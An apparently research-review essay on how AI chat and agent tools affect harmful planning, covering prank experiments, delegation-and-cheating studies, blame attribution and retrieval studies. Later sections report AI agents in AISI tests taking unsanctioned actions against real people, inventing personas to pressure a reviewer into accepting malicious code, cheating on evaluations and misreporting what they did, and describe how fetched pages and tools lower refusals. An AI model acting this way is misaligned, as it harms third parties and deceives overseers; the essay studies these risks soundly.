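It is also unclear which comparison the harm result for evaluation is based on. The chatbot may have been associated with more harmful ideas when people used it for evaluation than when they used it for other things, as in the example above. Or it may have been associated with more harmful ideas than the avatar was when people used both for evaluation. Under the second reading, the result would be evidence about text and speech, but it would be little evidence about whether evaluation is riskier than brainstorming. Theobald and colleagues' discussion favours the first reading, because it compares evaluating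 ideas with generating them.

The type of help plausibly matters, at least for ordinary creativity. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) concludes from randomised experiments that AI can increase creativity, but that the mode of assistance "matters greatly", and that it can also shape people's creative abilities in the long term. A five-minute session cannot measure long-term effects.

### Chatbot or avatar

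The avatar did not make people's ideas more harmful than the notebook did. The only other clear difference between the two kinds of AI was that people who gathered information from the avatar had higher-quality ideas than people who gathered it from the chatbot.

One possible reason is that people can copy text from a chatbot without much thought, whereas they have to listen to a spoken answer and put it in their own words. Another is that talking to a character feels more like working with a teammate, which might make people try harder. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the avatar added both a face and a voice. A third group with a voice but no face would help separate them.

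In an exploratory analysis, people who used the chatbot to generate ideas were also in a less positive mood. They may have disliked having a machine do the enjoyable part, or the chatbot may have refused to help. Mood could matter because people who feel bad about a prank may be less keen to carry it out, but the experiment did not test this.

The avatar group was also noticeably smaller than the others. When 180 people are assigned at random, with an equal chance of joining each group, the sizes are at least this uneven about 11% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. But the avatar might also have had technical problems, or impatient people might have given up on it. If so, the people who remained were more patient, which could itself explain why their ideas were better. Theobald and colleagues report that they assigned people to the groups, but they don't say whether they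 did so at random or how many people dropped out.

### What groups of this size can detect

Theobald and colleagues don't report averages, standard deviations or effect sizes, so it is impossible to tell how much less harmful the AI users' pranks were. The group sizes do allow a calculation of how large a difference has to be before the experiment would probably find it. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the smallest detectable difference in standard deviations is roughly

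smallest detectable *d* ≈ 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance.

For the avatar and the notebook, this gives 2.8 × √(1/47 + 1/69) = 0.53. The figure is 0.49 for the chatbot and the notebook, and 0.54 for the avatar and the chatbot. Combining the two AI groups and comparing them with the notebook group lowers the figure to 0.43. A difference of 0.53 is quite large. Someone picked at random from the higher group would outscore someone picked at random from the lower group about 65% of the time.

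The experiment could therefore easily miss smaller effects. If the avatar and notebook groups had scored exactly the same on originality, the 95% confidence interval would still have run from about −0.37 to 0.37. So the lack of a reported effect on originality or quality is weak evidence that AI has none. The same applies to the lack of a reported difference in harm between the avatar and the chatbot.

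Small groups also make significant results likely to overstate the true difference, because only large observed differences reach significance. If the team compared the groups in pairs in the usual way, a difference between the chatbot and the notebook had to be at least 0.34 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference were only 0.2, every significant result would exaggerate it by at least 70%. AI probably did lower harm in this experiment, but the true reduction is likely smaller than the observed one.

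### Why AI might make ideas less harmful

Refusals are the obvious explanation. A tool modelled on ChatGPT may have declined to suggest anything nasty, and a refusal would also have used up part of the five minutes. But there are at least three others:

- The chatbot may have answered willingly but mildly, for example by suggesting balloons in the rivals' changing room, and people may have adopted the suggestion.
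- The people with a notebook had longer to develop their own ideas.
- People may have behaved better because typing to something that answers feels like being watched.

If refusals or mild suggestions caused the reduction, it should disappear with an uncensored model, which might even make people's ideas more harmful than they would be without AI. If the cause was lost brainstorming time or a feeling of being watched, an uncensored model should still make ideas less harmful. If transcripts of the conversations showed that pranks were milder even among people who never received a refusal, refusals could not be the whole explanation.

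Hunter and Elson's March 2025 report addresses this question more directly, with a set of studies on constrained and unconstrained tools. As in the prank experiment, people responded to a social threat, and the researchers looked at how they used AI to gather information. Hunter and Elson reason that language models can combine large amounts of information, so people are no longer limited by their own knowledge. They found that the constrained tool suppressed harmful ideas, and concluded that AI's effect on the novelty and harm of people's ideas depends on how far guidelines constrain it.

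The report's abstract omits sample sizes, effect sizes, and the baseline against which the constrained tool suppressed harm. If the baseline was an unconstrained tool, the result shows what constraints do. If it was no tool at all, the finding is essentially the same as in the prank experiment and leaves all of the explanations above open.

Even if the two tools clearly differ, unconstrained AI may not make people's ideas more harmful. Suppose harm averages 2.5 with a notebook, 2.3 with an unconstrained tool and 2.0 with a constrained one (again, invented numbers). The constraints reduce harm by 0.3 points, but people with the unconstrained tool still have milder ideas than people with no AI. A study needs all three groups to distinguish this case from one in which unconstrained AI raises harm.

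Hunter and Elson also infer that safeguards can prevent people from planning attacks, which is a big step from evidence about milder responses to a social threat. Someone planning an attack, unlike a participant in an online study, has a reason to try another tool after a refusal, and public chatbots don't all refuse the same things. A lack of knowledge also rarely stops people from thinking of a good prank, so these tasks may underestimate how much a tool that supplies information could contribute to a more technical plan.

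The two works shouldn't count as independent confirmations either, because they come from the same team, use the same kind of task and may share participants.

### Does help with ordinary creativity carry over?

AI makes people slightly more creative on harmless tasks. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants, on tasks such as writing stories, inventing products and finding unusual uses for objects. In the 21 experiments that compared people with and without AI, the average gain was 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.53). With a gain of this size, a randomly chosen person with AI is more creative than a randomly chosen person without it about 58% of the time.

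The true effects vary widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.57 around this average. If they roughly follow a bell curve, AI makes people less creative in almost a third of such settings. The average is also barely distinguishable from zero, and removing any one of certain studies makes the confidence interval include zero.

Laypeople gained 0.65 standard deviations, while academics and business people gained nothing. The gain was 0.74 for inventing products but only 0.05 for creative writing. GPT-3.5 was associated with a larger gain (0.59) than the newer and more capable GPT-4 (0.09), possibly because different studies used the models for different tasks. Both models are several generations old, so this pattern is a poor guide to current ones.

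If AI had improved originality in the prank experiment by 0.27, its average effect on ordinary creativity, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference between the chatbot and the notebook. Detecting a gain of that size reliably takes about 215 people per group. But the participants were mostly ordinary people recruited online, who are closest to the laypeople in the meta-analysis. If they had gained 0.65, each AI group would have had a better than 90% chance of showing a significant improvement over the notebook.

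Theobald and colleagues predicted such an improvement and would presumably have reported it if they had found it. So AI probably didn't help with the pranks as much as it usually helps laypeople with ordinary tasks, though a modest benefit is still possible. Possible reasons for the gap include the short session and safeguards, since chatbots rarely refuse requests for product ideas.

When people leave the inventing entirely to AI, the relevant comparison is AI against people working alone. Across 100 such comparisons, Holzner and colleagues found almost no difference in creativity (−0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16). However, there were signs that studies favourable to AI were missing from the sample, and correcting for this statistically gave AI an advantage of 0.36. GPT-4 was also ahead of people by about 0.50. These results make it hard to dismiss outsourced ideas as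 generally unoriginal, even though in the prank experiment, using AI to generate ideas was associated with less original results than using it to gather information.

AI also makes different people's ideas more alike. It reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), a much larger effect than the gain in creativity. This estimate comes from only six experiments in four studies, one of which is an outlier, but the reduction is still 0.66 without the outlier.

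One of those four studies was Doshi and Hauser's experiment on short stories. According to PsyPost's *New study on AI-assisted creativity reveals an interesting social dilemma*, 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received ideas from AI. They found the stories with AI ideas more creative and more enjoyable, and the improvement was largest for the least creative writers. But those stories also resembled each other more.

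The same could happen with harmful ideas. If many people who want revenge ask the same chatbot, their ideas might become more original individually but easier to predict as a group. That would help people whose job is to anticipate attacks, since they could ask the chatbot the same questions. But if the shared suggestion is effective, many people would have it. The loss of diversity across a group is also not evidence about the risk from one determined person, who needs only one idea.

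Nobody seems to have measured this for harmful ideas, but NCITE could do so with data it already has. Each of the 180 participants described one prank, so the team could check whether the pranks in the chatbot group resemble each other more than those in the notebook group.

### The argument that AI helps at every stage

*Harnessing Harm*, a 2025 review by the same team, starts from the finding in research on ordinary creativity that AI can help people produce new and useful ideas. d'Amato and colleagues argue that, since some ideas are malicious, AI could also help people at every stage of producing and carrying out new and harmful ones.

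As a claim about what is possible, this is almost certainly right, because one useful answer to one vengeful person at each stage would be enough. How much AI helps on average would be more informative, but there the argument has a gap because it assumes that a tool that helps with product ideas will also help with malicious ones. Safeguards are meant to prevent this, and in the prank experiment the average effect on harm was in the opposite direction.

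The experiment provides little evidence on most of the stages. It could not test problem construction, because the researchers gave everyone the problem. The results for gathering information partly fit the review's argument. When people relied on AI to gather information, their ideas were more original than when they relied on it to generate ideas. The team also describes these ideas as more harmful, but gives no separate result for harm. The results do not support the review's argument about idea generation, the stage that most people would worry about first.

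Evaluation is the stage that fits best, because someone who asks a chatbot to judge a prank has already supplied the malice, so a model that refuses to invent anything nasty may still give useful feedback. If so, safeguards would reduce harm more when people ask for ideas than when they ask for opinions. The evidence for this is one result with an unclear comparison, and Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly neglected this stage. Still, of the experiment's results, this one most deserves a larger follow-up.

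AI can also help at one stage without that help showing up in the final outcome. A chatbot might refine the ideas some people bring to it, while offering milder alternatives that stop others from thinking of anything harmful. Average harm could then fall even though AI helped some people cause more of it. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to use AI only for information, only for ideas, only for evaluation, or not at all. With 215 people in each group, about 860 in total, the experiment could reliably detect effects as small as the average gain in ordinary creativity.

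NCITE's later experiments with chatbots don't include this comparison. NCITE's September 2025 plan left out evaluation, which the earlier experiment had linked to more harmful ideas, and its newer design doesn't vary what people use AI for. The June 2026 study by d'Amato and colleagues included evaluation again, but people worked with an autonomous system instead of a chatbot.

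## Handing the planning to an agent that acts on its own

People who delegate planning to an AI only have to state a goal, which could make them more willing to cause harm even if the AI plans nothing they couldn't have thought of themselves.

Suppose the helper whose neighbour won't pay for the renovation tells an AI agent to get his money back and make the neighbour regret cheating him. He hasn't mentioned threats, forged documents or rumours, so he doesn't have to see himself as someone who would use them, but the agent may choose one of these to reach the goal. If he approves the plan, or doesn't stop it, he can end up causing harm that he would never have planned step by step. A friend given the same task might have refused or told him to calm down, but an AI agent without suitable safeguards may carry it out.

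In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about cheating. People often pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. The researchers call this a moral cost, and argue that delegation lowers it when people can get an AI to cheat without telling it how. They also argue that machines don't face the moral cost that sometimes leads human assistants to refuse. They tested both parts of the argument in 13 experiments.

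Delegation also makes harmful ideation harder to measure. People who let an agent come up with all the ideas have none of their own to count, so they would score lower on a test of revenge ideas than people who write down their own, even if the agent's plan was nastier than anything they would have written. Researchers also have to look at what people ask for and what they accept.

### Cheating with a dial

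The first two studies used a standard test of dishonesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a simple algorithm. Those who delegated instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for which number to report for each possible roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports (honest, sometimes too high, or always six). The rest set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

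The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that people in the delegation groups could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of them delegated, whichever interface they had. The table shows the share of people who were completely honest. For the second study, it leaves out those who could have delegated but didn't.

| Who or what reported the rolls | Honest (approximate) | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
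|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A machine following explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A machine trained on chosen examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A machine with a goal set on a dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall so much when people delegated through explicit rules, since someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" can hardly deny what they are doing. Delegation seems to reduce honesty somewhat even when the instructions are explicit. Honesty also fell about as much when people had to delegate as when they chose to, so the result doesn't just come from dishonest people choosing to delegate.

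But the 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers scored the dial. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would look honest about 14% of the time. People who reported the rolls themselves counted as cheats only if they misreported a number. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared the reported numbers, but random dial settings would raise those too.

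Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole effect. People with the examples or the dial were more likely to cheat fully rather than partly, whereas random dial settings would produce five partial cheats for every full one. Participants had also seen an animation explaining their interface. Still, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### Why vagueness makes cheating easier

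A vague goal could help people cheat in two ways. They may not know what the machine will do, which gives them an excuse. Or they may know, but feel better about it because "maximize profit" doesn't sound like lying.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues tested the two explanations separately in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*. They told some participants exactly how the algorithm would behave for each input. These participants engaged with the information and understood it, but cheated as much as the others. Changing the label from "maximize profit" to "maximize cheating" reduced cheating substantially. These results favour the second explanation, at least for a simple algorithm whose behaviour is easy to explain.

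Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist who did not work on the original study, gave a similar interpretation to Scientific American. She said that lying hurts people's self-image, and that this harm may be smaller when they only nudge someone else towards a lie, especially if that "someone" is a machine. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the study's researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares delegating to a machine to sending a drone into a shop to fetch an item instead of shoplifting in person.

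If the same applies to harmful plans, showing users every step an agent intends to take may do little to deter them. Bluntly calling the plan revenge might work better.

It is less clear whether people feel less responsible when they delegate. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions at the end of each study, but found no clear pattern. People may have been reluctant to admit guilt, or may have felt it only while deciding. Still, the researchers inferred these feelings from how people behaved.

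The dial is also an unusual way to instruct an AI, since people normally write to current agents in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants each wrote one such instruction for a chatbot and one for a human agent, and reported some rolls themselves. Participants said 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as under explicit rules. Outside raters put the figure at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Neither measure showed that people asked chatbots to cheat more than they asked humans.

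The fourth study used a tax task instead of a die roll. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a tax. The 695 people in the analysis wanted the human agent to declare 85.0% of their income on average and the chatbot 82.9%. This difference was statistically significant but small, and outside raters could not detect it in the instructions. The team excluded another 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task.

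So people cheat more through a machine than when they act themselves, but there is little evidence that they request more cheating from a machine than from a human assistant. Machine and human assistants differ more in what they do after receiving the request.

### Assistants that rarely refuse

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions. In the die-roll study, these people could earn a bonus for doing what the instruction writer wanted. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating. AI models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

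The gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the die-roll instructions meant for the other, so it didn't come from how people phrased their requests. AI could therefore increase cheating even if people's intentions stayed the same. If 20 out of 100 people asked for full cheating, human agents would carry out five to eight of the requests, while AI agents would carry out 19 at the die-roll rate and 12 at the tax rate.

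The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All are several generations old, and newer models may refuse more or less often. GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to warnings against dishonesty. The most effective warning for all four was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. Rahwan points out in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview that someone who plans to cheat has no reason to add such a ban.

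People may also choose an agent because it is dishonest. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

### From a few cents to hurting someone

Die-roll cheating predicts some dishonest behaviour outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These acts don't usually involve wanting someone to suffer.

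This matters because a revenge plan is meant to cause harm. The angry helper wants his neighbour to be worse off, while a cheat would usually be just as happy if nobody lost anything. Some people also want to take revenge themselves, and might find it less satisfying if a machine did it for them. Others may feel so justified that they feel little guilt about planning harm, so delegating the planning would do little to reduce it. If the moral-cost explanation is right, delegation should matter most for people who are tempted to hurt someone but would be ashamed to plan it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

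The cheating tasks also require no invention. Reporting sixes obviously pays the most, so the agent gives the user a moral excuse but no ideas. An agent given the goal of making a neighbour regret something has to find a method, and the user may really not know what it will be. That makes his excuse more believable than that of someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit".

Full cheating on the die rolls earned people only 25 cents, so it is hard to say how higher stakes would change the result. People have much stronger moral reservations about serious harm. Delegation could therefore have a larger effect by easing them, but people may also be so reluctant that being able to give a vague instruction makes no difference. The AI's obedience is less likely to extend to serious harm. Compliance was lower in the tax task, where cheating took money from a charity, and Köbis and colleagues note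 that leading models have strong, though imperfect, safeguards against giving advice on crime.

Experiments with electric shocks come closer to deliberate harm. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim, and the commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful shocks. The researchers measured intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when one feels in control of them, as a sign of how far people felt they were causing the result. Agents had a weaker sense of control when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders also had a weaker sense of control when they coerced an agent. Both can therefore feel less responsible, rather than responsibility simply moving from the agent to the commander.

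*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* adds a machine to this design. Participants could earn a little money by ordering either another person or a non-humanoid robot to deliver a real, mildly painful shock. The paper suggests that the type of agent might matter because people imagine what another being with intentions might do when it is present, and this may weaken their feeling that they are the ones acting. A machine that seems to have no intentions should have less of this effect. By the same reasoning, an AI that converses and makes its own decisions might make its user feel less responsible than a simple script would, even if both did the same thing.

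### Who gets the blame

People may also find delegation attractive if they expect others to blame them less. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants on a fictional case in which an AI hacks bank accounts. In the first, 50 participants read that a user had asked the AI to generate money and that the AI chose to do this by hacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses than the user and better able to foresee them.

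The later experiments varied who made which decisions. In one, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
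| The user asked for money, and a two-part AI planned and did the hacking | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool) |

When the user asked only for money, his blame fell by 37 points. Oddly, it fell no further when the AI also chose the goal, and he still received about 49 points of blame for something he hadn't asked for. Splitting the AI into two parts lowered his blame to 28 points, although his contribution was the same. In another experiment, when participants also had to judge the company that had built the AI without proper safety tests, they judged the user less harshly but the AI about the same.

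Participants blamed people more than machines for the same choice. When the AI asked a human to generate money and the human decided to hack banks, participants gave the human about 94 points for blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made this decision.

These results don't yet show that delegation would protect someone who wants to do harm. In the stories, the user either has an innocent goal or explicitly orders a crime. None of them covers a user who has a harmful goal but leaves the method open, such as the helper who wants his neighbour to regret something. The 37-point drop could therefore come from the user's innocence, his vagueness or both. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the AI into two parts hardly changed how people judged him, which suggests that innocence matters a lot.

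A malicious user might still benefit by making a harmful goal sound innocent. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew what the user had intended, whereas investigators would have to infer it. Rahwan makes this point about records of AI use, which may show that someone asked for maximum profit but not whether they meant it as a veiled request to cheat. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An explicit order to an AI can remain in a log, but there is usually no record of a private request to a friend.

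Strangers' judgments of a character in a story are also only indirect evidence of how users judge themselves, because someone can expect to escape blame and still feel guilty.

### When the agent goes further than its user

The AI in Carro and Lagnado's story commits a crime that its user never asked for. Real agents have done similar things in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

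Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people who pressed the human reviewer to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

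Ten out of 122 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI had switched off some of the developers' filters and deliberately given the agents internet access. It had also described some of the tasks wrongly, so the agents seemed to have no permitted way to succeed. Some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. AISI also can't tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional. But the incident does show that an agent can deceive people to reach a goal that didn't require deception.

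AISI believes that nearly impossible tasks push models towards such methods, although some agents used them even when they had what they needed to succeed legitimately. If AISI is right, agents acting for people with grievances might often use these methods, because many grievances have no easy legal remedy. For example, an agent might be asked to recover money from a neighbour who will never pay.

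An agent can also harm people its user never had in mind. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, OpenAI models in another test broke into a real website because it shared its name with the fictional company they were meant to attack.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in its analysis sometimes used methods that were out of scope or against the rules. CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* lists the five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. GPT-5.4 used such methods 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models weren't consistently worse. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they didn't always acknowledge it, and they described it as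 wrong less than half of the time. So a user who sets a goal and later asks how the agent reached it may not get an accurate answer.

### Planning harm with an agent that oversteps

The NCITE study of June 2026 is the most direct evidence on how people react when an AI agent acts on its own during harmful planning. In it, d'Amato and colleagues had people hand malevolent planning tasks to an autonomous AI system, which then began to act in ways that conflicted with or went beyond what those people intended. The study examined how people generated and evaluated ideas, and how much they wanted to carry them out.

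People's willingness to carry out a plan depended on the situation, especially on what the system produced. Trust depended more on lasting attitudes that people already had. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that both trust and willingness to act depended heavily on whether the AI behaved as people expected, unless earlier attitudes also shape those expectations. If trust does survive a bad experience, someone who rejects an agent's first plan may still use the agent again.

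The study's abstract doesn't include the sample size, effect sizes, or whether overstepping made people more or less willing to act. Either effect is plausible. If the helper wants to embarrass his neighbour and the agent proposes burning down the flat, the proposal might shock the helper into dropping the idea. But it might also make a cruel rumour seem moderate by comparison, or persuade him that something he had dismissed would work.

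The emphasis on expectations suggests that unpleasant surprises put people off. If so, an agent that reliably does what its user wants would be more dangerous in malicious hands than one that often exceeds its instructions. Developers have good reasons to keep agents within their instructions, as the AISI incident shows, but this would also make agents more useful to people whose instructions are harmful. It would then matter more whether agents refuse such instructions.

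Conflicting with a user's intentions and exceeding them could also have different effects. An agent that proposes mediation when its user wants revenge may only annoy him, whereas an agent that exceeds his intentions has accepted his aim and gone further. Averaging users' reactions across both kinds of departure could hide a strong reaction to either.

The abstract also doesn't mention a control arm, which the study would need to show whether delegation itself increases people's desire to carry out a plan. A follow-up could borrow from the cheating experiments. Everyone would receive the same provocation, then some people would write their own revenge plan, others would give an agent explicit steps, and others would give it only a goal. Raters could then compare how harmful the accepted plans were, and participants could say how much they wanted to carry them out.

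In such an experiment, people would still see a plan before anything happened. A reluctant user can only stop a plan he sees in time, and the agents in AISI's exercise didn't wait for approval. With an agent like that, whether the user wants to carry out the plan may matter less than whether he was willing to set the goal.

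## Web search, tool use and multi-step research

An agent asked to make a neighbour regret something will probably start by searching for information. People also use chatbots to look things up, and in the prank experiment, those who gathered information with AI had more original ideas. But most research on search and harm involves no users and only compares a model's responses to harmful requests with and without search.

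A model with search writes a query, fetches a page and adds the page to its context (the text it works from) before answering. Several of these steps could raise harmful compliance. The page may contain facts that the model didn't learn in training, or its topic may make a refusal less likely. The model may also be less likely to refuse once it has started working on the request. An experiment that only switches search on and off can't separate these explanations.

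### The page and the fetching

In May 2026, Nawal and colleagues used a framework called AgentReveal to vary the later steps separately. They tested eight open models of up to 32 billion parameters on 320 harmful requests and 1,405 real web pages. They supplied each page's address themselves so that the query couldn't affect the results, and they used the same saved copy of the page in every condition. They scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, where 5 is full compliance.

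| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | Only the harmful request | 1.80 |
| Pasted page | The page's text and the request in one message | 2.47 |
| Agent | The address and the request together, so that it fetched the page and then answered | 2.66 |
| Separated | A harmless instruction to fetch the page, then the request in a second message | 2.44 |

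Letting the agent fetch the page raised harmfulness from 1.80 to 2.66, an increase of 0.86 points. Pasting the page in as text raised it to 2.47, so the content accounts for 0.67 points, or about 78% of the increase. The tool pathway accounts for the remaining 0.19 points, or 22%. That 0.19 is an average over eight models, three of which scored slightly lower when they fetched the page than when they received it as text.

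Tool use alone doesn't seem to make answers more harmful. In the separated condition, the models used the same tool, but their answers were about as harmful as with a pasted page. The score rose when the models fetched the page in response to the harmful request. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias: a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it.

The difference may also arise because a second message gives the model another chance to refuse. To test this, the researchers put a harmless greeting before the combined request. Across six models, this lowered harmfulness by 0.10 points, compared with 0.29 for separating the fetch from the request, so an extra message explains only about a third of the difference.

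They summarise the results in an equation:

rise in harmfulness = α + β*B* + γ*s*

- α is the effect of relevance: how much a page on the topic raises harmfulness even if it opposes the request and the model fetched it beforehand.
- β is the effect of commitment. *B* is 1 if the model fetches the page in response to the harmful request, and 0 otherwise.
- γ is the effect of stance. *s* runs from 0 for pages that oppose the request to 1 for pages that directly provide what it asks for.

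The commitment effect is 0.22 (2.66 − 2.44). Agents averaged 2.25 with the most opposed pages and 2.91 with the most enabling ones, so the stance effect is 0.66. With an opposed page, the total rise is 0.45, from 1.80 to 2.25. Subtracting the commitment effect leaves about 0.23 for relevance, if the effects are additive.

The equation is a rough summary because it fits a straight line across the five stance levels. Their averages are 2.25, 2.73, 2.71, 2.71 and 2.91, so nearly three quarters of the increase comes between the first level and the second. Each level also uses different pages, which may differ in length or authority as well as stance.

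### Why a warning can raise compliance

Even pages opposing a request, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, raised harmfulness. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat when it had no page to work from, but wrote one after fetching a fire-safety page about evacuating a building. It added that such threats are illegal.

Nawal and colleagues think that a page about a harmful topic activates what the model learned about that topic, whatever the page's attitude to it. If so, the page's topic should affect harmfulness more than any warning the page contains. When they replaced the relevant pages with irrelevant ones, average harmfulness fell to 1.72, slightly below the score without any page.

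The researchers also looked more closely at two of the models, in cases where a warning page had made the answer more harmful. The pages scored about 2 on the harmfulness scale and the answers scored above 4, so the models can't have copied most of the harm from the pages. For the larger model, the probability of starting with a refusal was 92% without a page and 30% with the warning page. It rose back to 81% when the researchers replaced the words about the harmful topic but kept the warning. Part of the drop to 30% comes from selecting cases in which the page raised the score, so the recovery to 81% is better evidence that the page's wording affected refusals.

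The effect's confidence interval excludes zero for only five of the eight models. The effect was also small in several of the six larger commercial models tested, all now old. It was 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures leave out requests for copyrighted text, where warning pages lowered harmfulness by 1.75 to 3.38 points in four of the six models. The researchers argue that pages about copyright enforcement aren't really about the requested work. That is plausible, but the exclusion also makes the pattern look more consistent than it was.

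Five of the six commercial models showed commitment bias. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite effect, with answers 0.37 points more harmful when fetching and asking were separate.

The team tried several defences, and none fully closed the gap between agents and models without retrieval:

- Checking pages before the model reads them worked badly. A safety classifier flagged only 39% of even the most enabling pages.
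- Replacing pages with summaries reduced the rise in harmfulness from 0.92 to 0.58 points in six models.
- Filtering the answers reduced the share of harmful ones from 46.4% to 5.1% for agents, compared with 3.6% for filtered answers without retrieval. However, the filter's false-positive rate for agents was 21 to 25%.

Fetching material in a separate step from asking the question has a smaller downside, and it raised accuracy on trivia questions from 69% to 85%. This separation is easiest when the user supplies the page, because an open search usually has to be based on the request.

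### Deciding to search, and having tools at all

AgentReveal mostly measures what happens after a model has a page. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), an October follow-up by the same team, examines the earlier decision whether to fetch it. Seven open models were given harmful requests, each with a web address. They fetched the page for 8 to 90% of these requests, depending on the model, but for at least 95% of requests to summarise the same page. Three commercial models fetched it for 21 to 44% of the harmful requests and 93 to 99% of the harmless ones. Models therefore often treat harmful requests differently even before reading the page.

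On average, 74.5% of the answers models gave after fetching a page were harmful. This figure doesn't measure the effect of fetching, because models probably fetch more often for requests they would have fulfilled anyway. Models can also give harmful answers without fetching. Mistral-7B fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but 67% of its answers were harmful because it usually answered from its training.

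About a third of the fetches for harmful requests came with a written refusal, so someone who read only the text would think the model had done nothing. This matters little when the tool only reads a web page, but it would matter a lot if the tool sent messages or made payments.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, studied tools that carry out actions. Without tools, the eight open models they tested refused 73% to almost 100% of harmful requests. When the researchers provided the tools and told the models to act, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Refusals also fell in all eight models when the researchers provided the tools but told the models to reply in words. Telling a model to behave like an agent, without giving it tools, had no consistent effect.

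The researchers could still detect from the models' internal activity that the requests were harmful, so the models seem to have kept this information, but it led to refusals less often. Part of the gap could come from differences in scoring. A language model judged the conversations, while the researchers checked for particular tool calls in the conditions with tools.

Agents that operate a computer have a related weakness. In *SEAM*, general-purpose models often carried out a harmful action when they had to combine information from several screens to see the danger. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the danger, they carried out the action in only 1 to 22% of cases, but two specialised computer-use agents still did so in 72% and 51%. Most of these models therefore failed because they did not put the information together.

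### Research in many steps

Deep research agents plan an investigation, search repeatedly and write a long report. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, sent 313 harmful requests to seven open models, both alone and as part of such an agent. A language model judged that the models alone complied with at most 1% of the requests and the agents with 10 to 63%. A second measure combined compliance, how fully the answers met the harmful aim, and the value of the knowledge they provided. The models alone averaged 0.01 or less on this measure, while the agents averaged 1.73 to 2.31.

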